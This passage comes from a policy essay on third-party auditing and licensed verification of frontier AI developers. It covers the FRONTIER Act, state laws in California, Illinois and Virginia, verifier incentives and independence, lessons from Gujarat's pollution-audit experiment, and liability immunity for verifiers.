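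Supporters of audits can reply that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour. Staff who know that an auditor will ask for test results in December have a reason to run the tests in January. Financial audits discourage fraud even though they also come after the event. This reply has merit, but a company can correct its accounts the following year, whereas nobody can take back stolen model weights. For the few decisions that matter most, the same auditor could check before release that the company had completed every step its framework requires. This check would take days if the records were in order and would not require the auditor to judge whether the model was safe.

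Poor records are a harder problem. The audit provisions in Illinois, New York and the FRONTIER Act do not require a developer to record its tests and decisions as it makes them. If a committee approved a release after an unrecorded conversation, an auditor a year later would have to rely on the memories of people with an incentive to remember the discussion as careful. Transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal use would give the auditor some dated documents to compare with staff accounts. Legislators could improve on this by requiring developers to write and sign a short record of each threshold assessment and release decision on the day they make it.

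Auditors who lack evidence can also qualify their opinion or refuse to give one, and readers need to know when that has happened. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier to describe in its report any material limit on its access or information, but neither the Act nor Illinois requires the same of a compliance auditor. Both should require the auditor to list what it asked for and did not receive.

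## Licensed verifiers and the judgment of whether safeguards are adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, because a compliance audit does not test whether a developer promised enough. The bill specifies how often a verifier must report and how quickly the developer must respond. It gives much less guidance on what counts as adequate, and it does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems a verifier finds.

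### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have the skill but do not answer to voters. That lack of accountability matters little for steam boiler standards, since everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but it matters more for AI, where somebody has to decide how much risk is worth taking for the benefits.

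Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that show their methods achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because all of them must achieve the government's outcome. They hope that the prospect of profit will attract investment in better ways of checking AI.

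Licensing private verifiers works best when the government can measure their results. If one private regulator's clients had twice as many car crashes as another's, officials would soon notice. Fathom, which devised the independent verification organization (IVO) system, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes" in the same way. But AI catastrophes are too rare to use for comparing verifiers, and officials can't wait for one to judge a verifier whose job is to help prevent it.

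Hadfield and Clark's example of regulating bioweapon risk relies on expert judgment. The government would license companies to attack a model's safeguards and look for weaknesses. A group of experts would decide whether each company's work justified high confidence that terrorists could not use the model to make biological toxins. The experts would add more specific criteria as they learned more. This is a sensible way to start, but the government then needs much of the expertise it was supposed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would still have to recruit technical staff.

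They also warn that competition among private regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. Only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as very large frontier developers under the FRONTIER Act, so there may not be enough work for many verifiers.

### How a verifier gets a license

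The U.S. House of Representatives text requires an applicant to submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must cover:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how its methods would keep up with changes in AI;
- any subcontractors it would use;
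- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Read literally, that standard is impossible to meet, because a verifier can recommend better safeguards but cannot make a developer adopt them. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask whether the applicant's methods would reveal inadequate safeguards. Expert panels on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary.

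The system would take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have to retain a verifier by one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or by 90 days after they first qualified as very large, whichever was later. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due at the end of June. If the first license followed in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to retain a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until that July.

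The trigger is also badly designed. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin. But a single verifier with capacity for one client would start the countdown for every developer, and the others might have nobody to hire. A better rule would start the countdown once licensed verifiers had enough capacity for every covered developer.

### One cycle of assessment

A verifier would continually assess the developer's risk framework and governance, and how the developer monitors risks and mitigates those it detects. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. The verifier could subcontract specialised parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it.

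The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report must describe the verifier's methods and any limits on its work, identify deficiencies and recommend corrective action. The verifier sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot redact the government's copy first.

Suppose a report finds that a new kind of attack defeats a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests, and recommends that the developer offer detailed virology help only to laboratories it has vetted. If the developer receives the report on March 1 and takes all the time allowed, the cycle runs as follows.

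| Deadline | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | Developer and Under Secretary receive the report |
| March 15 | 14 | Developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do |
| March 22 | 21 | Verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
| March 31 | 30 | Developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original report |

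The developer can keep offering the model throughout these 30 days. The bill also does not require a verifier to assess a model before its release, so a developer could release a new model just after one report and have nearly six months before the next regular one.

The public would see less than officials, because the developer has to publish the verifier's report but not its own response or the verifier's opinion of that response. Readers would learn on March 31 that the verifier had recommended restricting virology help, but might never learn whether the company had agreed. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports would not automatically receive the response or the opinion. Requiring the developer to publish the opinion would add almost no burden and would make a bad response more embarrassing.

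A verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining, based on new information, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommendations would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its response is inaccurate or misleading. If it decided on May 1 that a model had gained a dangerous new capability and that its safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have to report by May 8. The developer would have until May 15 to respond, the verifier until May 22 to judge the response, and the developer until May 29 to send both documents to the Under Secretary. The bill does not require anyone to publish supplemental reports, although they would often contain the most important new information.

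The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, check whether a developer has carried out recommendations, or monitor a change in risk, for example after a critical safety incident. The bill does not require that the original verifier do this work, so the Under Secretary could apparently order a second opinion from a competitor. This would be a good way to catch a lenient verifier before it contributed to a disaster.

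If a verifier determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

All of these reports depend on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this comparison as the benchmark for a verifier's assessment. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, how to value a life, or what evidence a verifier needs to support a probability estimate.

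This leaves a lot open. In a hypothetical case, a verifier expects a model to produce $40 billion in benefits over the next year. The main danger is that the model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The verifier values each life at $10 million, so the epidemic would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of the epidemic that year | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Adequate |
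| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Adequate |
| 1 in 250 | $40 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Inadequate |

Two competent verifiers could examine the same test results, and one could estimate the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100. They would reach opposite verdicts, and nobody could prove either wrong, because there is no record of similar epidemics to check against. The benefits are uncertain too. If the second verifier valued the model at $200 billion, it would approve the model while still estimating the chance at 1 in 100.

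Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard while leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. But verifiers that chose different probabilities of harm would in effect apply different standards, even if the wording were the same. Developers would then have a reason to choose a verifier with lower estimates of harm.

The test is flawed even if the estimates are exactly right, because it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. A developer can therefore skip a cheap precaution if its model already passes. Suppose the chance of the epidemic is 1 in 500, for an expected loss of $20 billion, and a $100 million filter would halve that chance. The filter would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, a hundred times its cost. But the model passes without it, and the bill defines corrective actions as those necessary to reach an acceptable level, so the verifier would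 have no clear basis for recommending the filter. Negligence law handles this better because courts consider whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

The bill also has verifiers judge each model's risk separately. If five companies each had a model with a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing an epidemic, all five would pass. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be nearly 10 percent, assuming the risks were independent.

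There are good reasons to consider a model's benefits when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. A model that speeds up vaccine research might prevent more epidemics than it causes, and delaying it would lead to more deaths. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, although they can rely on clinical trials. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably prohibit every frontier model.

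A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe could supplement the benefit test. Verifiers would still disagree about probabilities, but a model's commercial value could not justify a risk above the ceiling. Congress itself would probably have to add the ceiling, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation entirely by comparing benefits and risks.

A more modest option is for the Under Secretary to require verifiers to give a range for each probability, explain how they arrived at it, and state what estimate would reverse their verdict. The power to set minimum requirements for assessments would allow this. Readers could then tell a model that passed easily from one that barely passed.

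### When a developer rejects a recommendation

In the March example, suppose the developer replies on time that it will not restrict help with virology, because doing so would hurt legitimate researchers. The verifier issues an opinion that the response is inadequate. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes the original report by March 31. As the bill is written, the developer has not broken any rule.

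Section 5 would let a court fine a developer for failing to retain a verifier, give it access, respond to its reports or publish them. Misrepresenting or omitting something important in a post-assessment report would also be a violation. But the developer only has to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take" to implement the recommendations. A prosecutor could argue that this wording assumes the developer will take some action, but the section contains no separate duty to act and does not require the developer to achieve an acceptable level of mitigation.

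The drafters may have meant to require corrective action. One sentence extends the section's "corrective action obligations" to risks from internal use, which suggests they thought the section created such obligations. But they also foresaw that developers might refuse, since the bill protects a verifier from losing its license over an unsafe model if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them.

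If a company refused, the Under Secretary would know within 30 days and could order further assessments. If an epidemic followed, victims' lawyers could use the report to show that the company had ignored a warning. But the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model only if the catastrophic risk is imminent. Otherwise, even if safeguards were inadequate, the government could apparently do little except order more reports.

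Regulations might close this gap. Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to issue "Provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." The more natural reading is that a verifier must correct its own failings or lose its license, because the provision appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers, and developers are not licensed. But the Under Secretary could read it as a power to order developers to make corrections.

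The history of the phrase supports the narrower reading, because the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, used almost identical words in its list of rules for licensing verifiers. Even if a court accepted the broader reading, the penalties in section 5 apply to violations of particular subsections and do not mention the regulations. Section 3(c)(4) is therefore a weak basis for forcing a developer to act.

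The Under Secretary might do better to use the minimum requirements for risk frameworks, which could require every very large developer to promise in its framework to carry out a verifier's recommendations or take equally effective measures. A developer that broke the promise would violate its duty to comply with its framework, and the bill does provide penalties for that violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms that frameworks are supposed to conform to the minimum requirements, although section 4 of the bill does not say so directly.

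Amending the bill would be safer. Congress could require developers to implement each recommendation, or an equally effective alternative, by a set date unless the Under Secretary agreed that the recommendation was unnecessary. Verifiers will sometimes be wrong, and a private company should not have the final say over another company's product. Letting developers appeal to a public official would address both problems.

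### The earlier federal draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have had licensed verifiers check both compliance and the adequacy of safeguards at every large frontier developer. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, who would have checked each developer twice a year.

These provisions would have expired after three years. If the system had taken as long to start as in the FRONTIER Act example above, it would have expired about six months after the first reports, which is too soon to find out whether verification works.

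The FRONTIER Act assigns compliance checks to a separate auditor, but it also requires the developer's post-assessment report to include the verifier's determination of whether the developer followed its framework. This determination is missing from the list of what the verifier itself must report, and the requirement may be left over from the earlier draft. Congress should keep the requirement and add the determination to the verifier's own list of duties, because a good plan provides little safety if nobody follows it, and the verifier might notice violations that the auditor missed.

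### How verification became voluntary in California

California's SB 813 also began as a more ambitious bill. In an early version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to legislative summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. In lawsuits over injuries or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

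By January 2026, legislators had dropped that presumption and given a new state commission the job of designating verifiers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The California State Assembly described a later version in which the commission would have written minimum standards, focused on compliance with state law, and advanced standards, focused on whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements.

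On August 24, legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill, according to BSA, a software trade association. They also made clear that developers would not have to hire a verifier. Governor Newsom signed the bill 16 days later.

The law that remains, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. Applicants must explain their methods and qualifications, and the agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Each IVO must report on its methods every year. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

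The California law has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test. Designation would show that the state considered a verifier competent, but the verifier could choose its own definition of acceptable risk. Two designated verifiers could therefore approve very different safeguards without either breaking the law.

BSA still considers state rules for verifiers premature. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it opposed SB 813 and its companion law AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, because national and international standards were still developing. This is a reasonable objection to forcing companies to follow California's standards, but a much weaker one to a voluntary system, although one state's criteria could still influence others.

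### Virginia's study

Virginia's SB 384, as introduced, would also have created a licensing system. The state's information technology agency would have licensed verifiers, but developers would not have been required to use them. For each risk, an applicant would have had to define an acceptable level, propose measurable outcomes and targets, and identify its data sources. The FRONTIER Act should borrow this requirement, because officials could then compare applicants' standards before licensing them.

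The bill would also have let the agency license a verifier for particular risks only. This makes sense because an organisation that is good at testing for bioweapons may know little about models that evade human control. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a general license and lets them subcontract work they cannot do themselves. That is simpler for developers, but the lead verifier might not know enough to tell whether its subcontractor did a good job.

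Legislators replaced the licensing plan with a study, enacted identically as HB 797 and SB 384. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards and methods, other states' practices and the cost. If the commission recommends a framework for verifiers, it must also examine licensing and decide which agency could run it. The report was due on November 1, 2026.

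It is sensible to find out whether risks can be measured before licensing people to measure them. A study of existing methods may find them poor, but this could be partly because nobody has had to buy better ones. A small trial in which several verifiers separately assessed the same model would be more informative. If their estimates of the danger differed a hundredfold, it would be too early to rely on their verdicts.

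### Legal protection as a reward

A voluntary system needs to give developers a reason to join. Under the early version of SB 813, courts hearing negligence cases would have presumed that developers who joined had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs normally have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care anyway, so the presumption might have changed less than it seemed to. Its main effect could have been on juries, who would have heard that the law presumed the company to be careful, and on the amounts plaintiffs would accept in settlements.

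Verification could be worth its cost to a developer even if it only slightly reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year for verification and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit. If certification reduced that chance to 1.5 percent, it would save $10 million a year in expected damages, twice the cost of verification.

Offering legal protection in return for certification gives developers a stronger reason to seek verification for ordinary injuries than for the catastrophes that frontier laws address. A company with $20 billion in assets cannot pay for $1 trillion in damage, so protection from a judgment that large would be worth little more to it than protection from a $20 billion one.

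It is also risky to offer protection before anyone knows whether verification works. If a lenient verifier certified a dangerous model, the developer would gain an undeserved defence, and victims would find it harder to win compensation. Developers would look for the cheapest certificate that came with the presumption. A legislature could reduce this problem by denying protection to a company that hid information from its verifier or rejected its recommendations, but an incompetent verifier would still cause harm.

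The final version of SB 813 is more cautious. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a company's audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can use the audit in its defence, and the plaintiff can point out what the audit missed. This is fairer than the presumption, but it gives developers less reason to hire a verifier. The FRONTIER Act makes verification mandatory, so it does not need to offer developers a similar incentive, though it does protect verifiers from most lawsuits.

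### Mandatory or voluntary verification

Voluntary verification lets verifiers make mistakes while the stakes are lower, and the state does not force companies to pay for methods that may not work. Customers and insurers might also come to demand verification, which would make the market grow without a mandate.

Voluntary verification would produce the least information about the companies that most need checking. A developer with good safeguards would get a favourable report to show its customers, while a reckless one would do better to stay out. A company that received a bad report could stop hiring verifiers.

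Voluntary systems may also attract too few customers to pay for better methods. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulatory services because investors are unlikely to fund a new industry that nobody has to use. Illinois's audit law may create some demand for California's IVOs, because a California designation would help an auditor show that it was competent. But California's criteria are due on January 1, 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so the designations will probably come too late for the first audits.

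The case against a mandate is that it could create the appearance of safety before anyone can reliably measure the risk. A verifier that had to reach a verdict every six months might approve a model for lack of evidence against it, and the developer could then advertise the approval. Foundation for American Innovation supporters reply that verifiers with good track records would attract clients, because no developer wants to work with one known to be slow or incompetent. That is true, but a developer may also prefer a verifier known to be lenient.

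Mandatory verification is still the better choice for the few companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. They can easily afford it, and a failure by any of them could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Even OpenAI, which the law would probably cover, supported SB 813 while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. The Under Secretary should let verifiers conclude that they cannot tell whether safeguards are adequate, so that weak evidence does not create false reassurance. A developer that received this finding would have to tighten its safeguards or provide better evidence.

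## Who pays the verifier and what keeps it independent

Developers can shop for a lenient verifier even when verification is mandatory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own licensed verifier (IVO), just as developers in Illinois choose their compliance auditors. This gives verifiers and auditors a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may lose them the client and a reputation for leniency is likely to attract others.

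Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Some also depend on developers for access to models and staff. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. It would threaten the existence of an assessor whose whole business relied on such access.

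### What a lenient report is worth

In a hypothetical example, a verifier makes a profit of $3 million a year from each client and expects to keep each one for five years, so a client is worth $15 million. If the verifier reports that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, there is a 40 percent chance that the developer will replace it. An honest report would therefore cost the verifier $6 million on average (40 percent of $15 million), which gives it an incentive to approve inadequate safeguards.

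A lenient report costs the verifier nothing unless the government finds out and revokes its license. With four such clients, the license is worth $60 million. Leniency that gains the verifier $6 million is therefore profitable if the chance of detection is below 10 percent.

| Verifier's situation | Expected cost of an honest report | Value of the license | Leniency pays if the chance of detection is below |
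|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | $6 million | $60 million | 10% |
| Four clients, plus equally profitable consulting for this one | $12 million | $60 million | 20% |
| One client | $6 million | $15 million | 40% |
| Four clients, assigned by the regulator | $0 | $60 million | Never |

A verifier with a single client has little to lose except that client, so it has a reason to favor the developer that pays it. This is a problem in a market with only a handful of developers. Favoritism is also unlikely to be detected, because the verifier would not have to lie. It could put the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 1,000 when 1 in 100 was just as defensible. A law should not depend on verifiers resisting this temptation, even though many would.

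### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on auditors' incentives. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports.

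Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and lasted two years. The economists left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one with four changes:

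- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, a procedure called back-checking;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

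Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, such as soot and dust, they reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit, while back-checks found 59 percent. Auditors reported 73 percent of particulate readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

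Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which faced the most severe penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few extreme readings raised the average effect, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

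Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. But auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimated the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that Gujarat's old system did not produce honest reports while plants chose and paid their auditors, even though it had most of the usual safeguards. These included certification, tests of competence and the threat of losing a license, which also feature in AI laws and bills.

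Back-checks, in which a second team repeats the first team's work, are harder to apply to AI models than to smoke measurements, because nobody can measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its chance of causing an epidemic. A second team could still rerun a test of bioweapons knowledge on the same saved version of a model, or check whether a company had really held the safety review it described. This would work well for compliance audits and for the factual parts of an adequacy assessment, but not for the final verdict.

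Assignment would also need to change, because an AI verifier may need months to understand a developer's systems, while an auditor in Gujarat spent about a day at a plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a lot about a client. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that, judging by recent American history, this is not enough without oversight.

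The plants that cleaned up most had reason to fear the regulator, which could cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI developer would have less effect if the government could do little about inadequate safeguards until a catastrophe was imminent, as is the case under the FRONTIER Act.

### Accountants, rating agencies and aircraft makers

Official inquiries in the United States have found similar conflicts in several industries. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a Senate subcommittee found that the company's board had failed to ensure that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was independent. The board had let Andersen sell Enron consulting and internal audit services while it audited Enron's accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

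Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a board to inspect audit firms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it.

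The inspections are valuable because they reveal bad audits before a company collapses. In 2023, inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Even so, 46 percent is a poor result for a profession with detailed standards and decades of practice, neither of which AI auditors have.

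Credit ratings are a closer comparison for adequacy assessments, because a rating agency also has to judge the chance of a rare disaster. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed bad models and weak oversight as well as pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, so the figure does not measure the effect of payment alone.

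A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, isolates that effect better. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Aircraft certification shows what can happen when the assessor works for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. A House committee investigated this arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. It concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the employees doing this work reported undue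 pressure. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by using outside verifiers and having them send their reports directly to the government.

### Bans on conflicts and disclosure of funding

The FRONTIER Act's explicit bans on mutual financial interests and result-dependent pay apply only to compliance auditors. For IVOs, whose judgments matter more, the U.S. House text leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. Congress should apply the explicit bans to IVOs too.

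Even a ban on result-dependent pay leaves in place a verifier's main incentive to please the developer, which could respond to a critical report by hiring somebody else the following year. The bill sets no minimum term for a verifier's contract and does not require a developer to explain why it changed verifiers. Public companies in the US must disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. The same rule would suit AI developers.

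Since a verifier must be independent of the AI industry but AI developers would be its main customers, the regulations will have to limit how much income a verifier can earn from one developer. The bill does not specify whether the public would see the funding information. It should require disclosure, because readers of a favourable report would want to know if the verifier earned 60 percent of its revenue from the developer.

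The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count the licensed verifiers, assess their capacity and their independence from the industry, and recommend changes. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, when there might not yet be any licensed verifiers. Later reports could be more useful if the GAO also had some assessments repeated. In Gujarat, measuring the pollution again revealed how inaccurate the audits were.

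### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 uses its register to discipline AI auditors. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An auditor also may not conduct an audit if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not silence or punish employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

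An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly in 2025, would have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct through a state website. This is an inexpensive way to find bad auditors, but the public would rarely know enough about a confidential audit to complain. The auditor's own staff would know more, so the whistleblower protection is probably more valuable.

The ban on auditors taking jobs with developers is too short if it ends with the audit. An auditor who hoped to work for a developer could write a lenient report and apply for a job soon afterwards. A one-year wait would reduce this temptation, but it would make it harder to recruit specialists, who often move between developers and safety organisations.

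Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's new laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. The laws may well improve the quality of auditors, but a company can still choose its auditor from the register, and the auditor's conflict of interest comes mainly from the client's power to switch to another auditor.

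### Losing a license

The FRONTIER Act's strongest threat to a lenient verifier is the loss of its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on finding that:

- the verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the verifier had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a material change had compromised its independence;
- its methods had become obsolete;
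- it had failed to meet its legal obligations;
- models it had verified did not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

The bill spares a verifier if the developer ignored its adequate recommendations, which gives verifiers a good reason to be frank. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, so they can later show they warned about whichever one mattered. Developers would then struggle to tell serious warnings from defensive ones. The regulations could help by requiring verifiers to rank their recommendations by how much risk each would remove.

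Discovering that a verified model is unsafe is harder because, unless there had already been a disaster, the Under Secretary would need a second assessment to challenge the verifier's verdict.

Officials may also hesitate to revoke a license when there are few verifiers. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four giant accounting firms instead of five, and regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another. If only two verifiers had licenses, revoking one license would leave the other verifier with a monopoly and perhaps more clients than it could handle. Officials could more easily use smaller penalties, such as a fine, a ban on new clients or a period of supervision. The bill bars verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers.

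### Immunity for verifiers

Under the bill, an IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model would be immune from all claims for losses arising from a catastrophic risk of that model. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A plaintiff must show that the verifier:

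- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit.

The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff cannot demand the verifier's internal documents until the verifier has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. Proving what a verifier intended without seeing its emails would be very hard. A verifier that followed the law and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations could not be liable.

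Some results of the immunity are hard to defend. If a verifier took a bribe to approve a model that then caused a $50 billion cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, the victims could not sue the verifier, because the exception does not cover property damage. Prosecutors could probably still charge it with bribery or lying to the government. Because the immunity applies only to catastrophic risk, a careless verifier might face an ordinary lawsuit over an accident that killed ten people but not over one that killed ten thousand.

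The argument for immunity is that nobody would work as a verifier without it. After a catastrophe, victims would sue everyone involved, and the losses could exceed any verifier's assets and any insurance policy's limits. Even a careful verifier could spend years in court, because its job is to make uncertain predictions, which look like poor judgment after a disaster.

This argument is stronger for large firms than for small ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a client's model causes a catastrophe and a court holds the verifier liable. A small firm worth $60 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $60,000 a year, far less than the $3 million profit in the earlier example. A firm with $10 billion at risk has an expected loss of $10 million a year and would turn the client down. Without protection, the market might consist mainly of firms with too little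 money to compensate victims fully. A large firm could try to limit its exposure by setting up a subsidiary, but clients and regulators might trust the subsidiary less.

The argument against immunity is that it removes one of the few pressures on a verifier to be strict. The threat of lawsuits makes firms check their own work and keep good records. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect firms and charge careless ones more. Victims' lawyers can uncover failures that a regulator would rather not disclose, including its own mistake in granting the license. With lawsuits almost ruled out, discipline would depend mostly on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

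Accounting firms audit public companies without anything like this immunity, which is some evidence that verifiers do not need so much. The bill does not give it to compliance auditors either. But neither job involves vouching for safeguards against an epidemic, so some limit on verifiers' liability is reasonable.

Capping a verifier's liability would be better than giving it near-total immunity. German law caps auditors' liability for ordinary negligence. Congress could cap a verifier's liability for honest mistakes at ten times its annual fee from the developer and require it to carry insurance for that amount. A verifier that charged $10 million would then risk $100 million, enough to make it and its insurer careful. The cap should not protect a verifier that acted recklessly or knowingly wrote a false report, whether the harm was to people or to property.

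### Other ways to choose and pay a verifier

The most direct remedy is for the regulator to assign verifiers, since a developer that does not choose its verifier cannot reward leniency with more work. The Under Secretary could select a verifier at random, for a term of perhaps three years, from the licensed verifiers with the right expertise and no ties to the developer. The selection should be random because an official could otherwise send a hostile verifier to a company the administration disliked. J-PAL reports that Gujarat's software assigns auditors automatically so that neither auditors nor regulators can influence who audits a plant.

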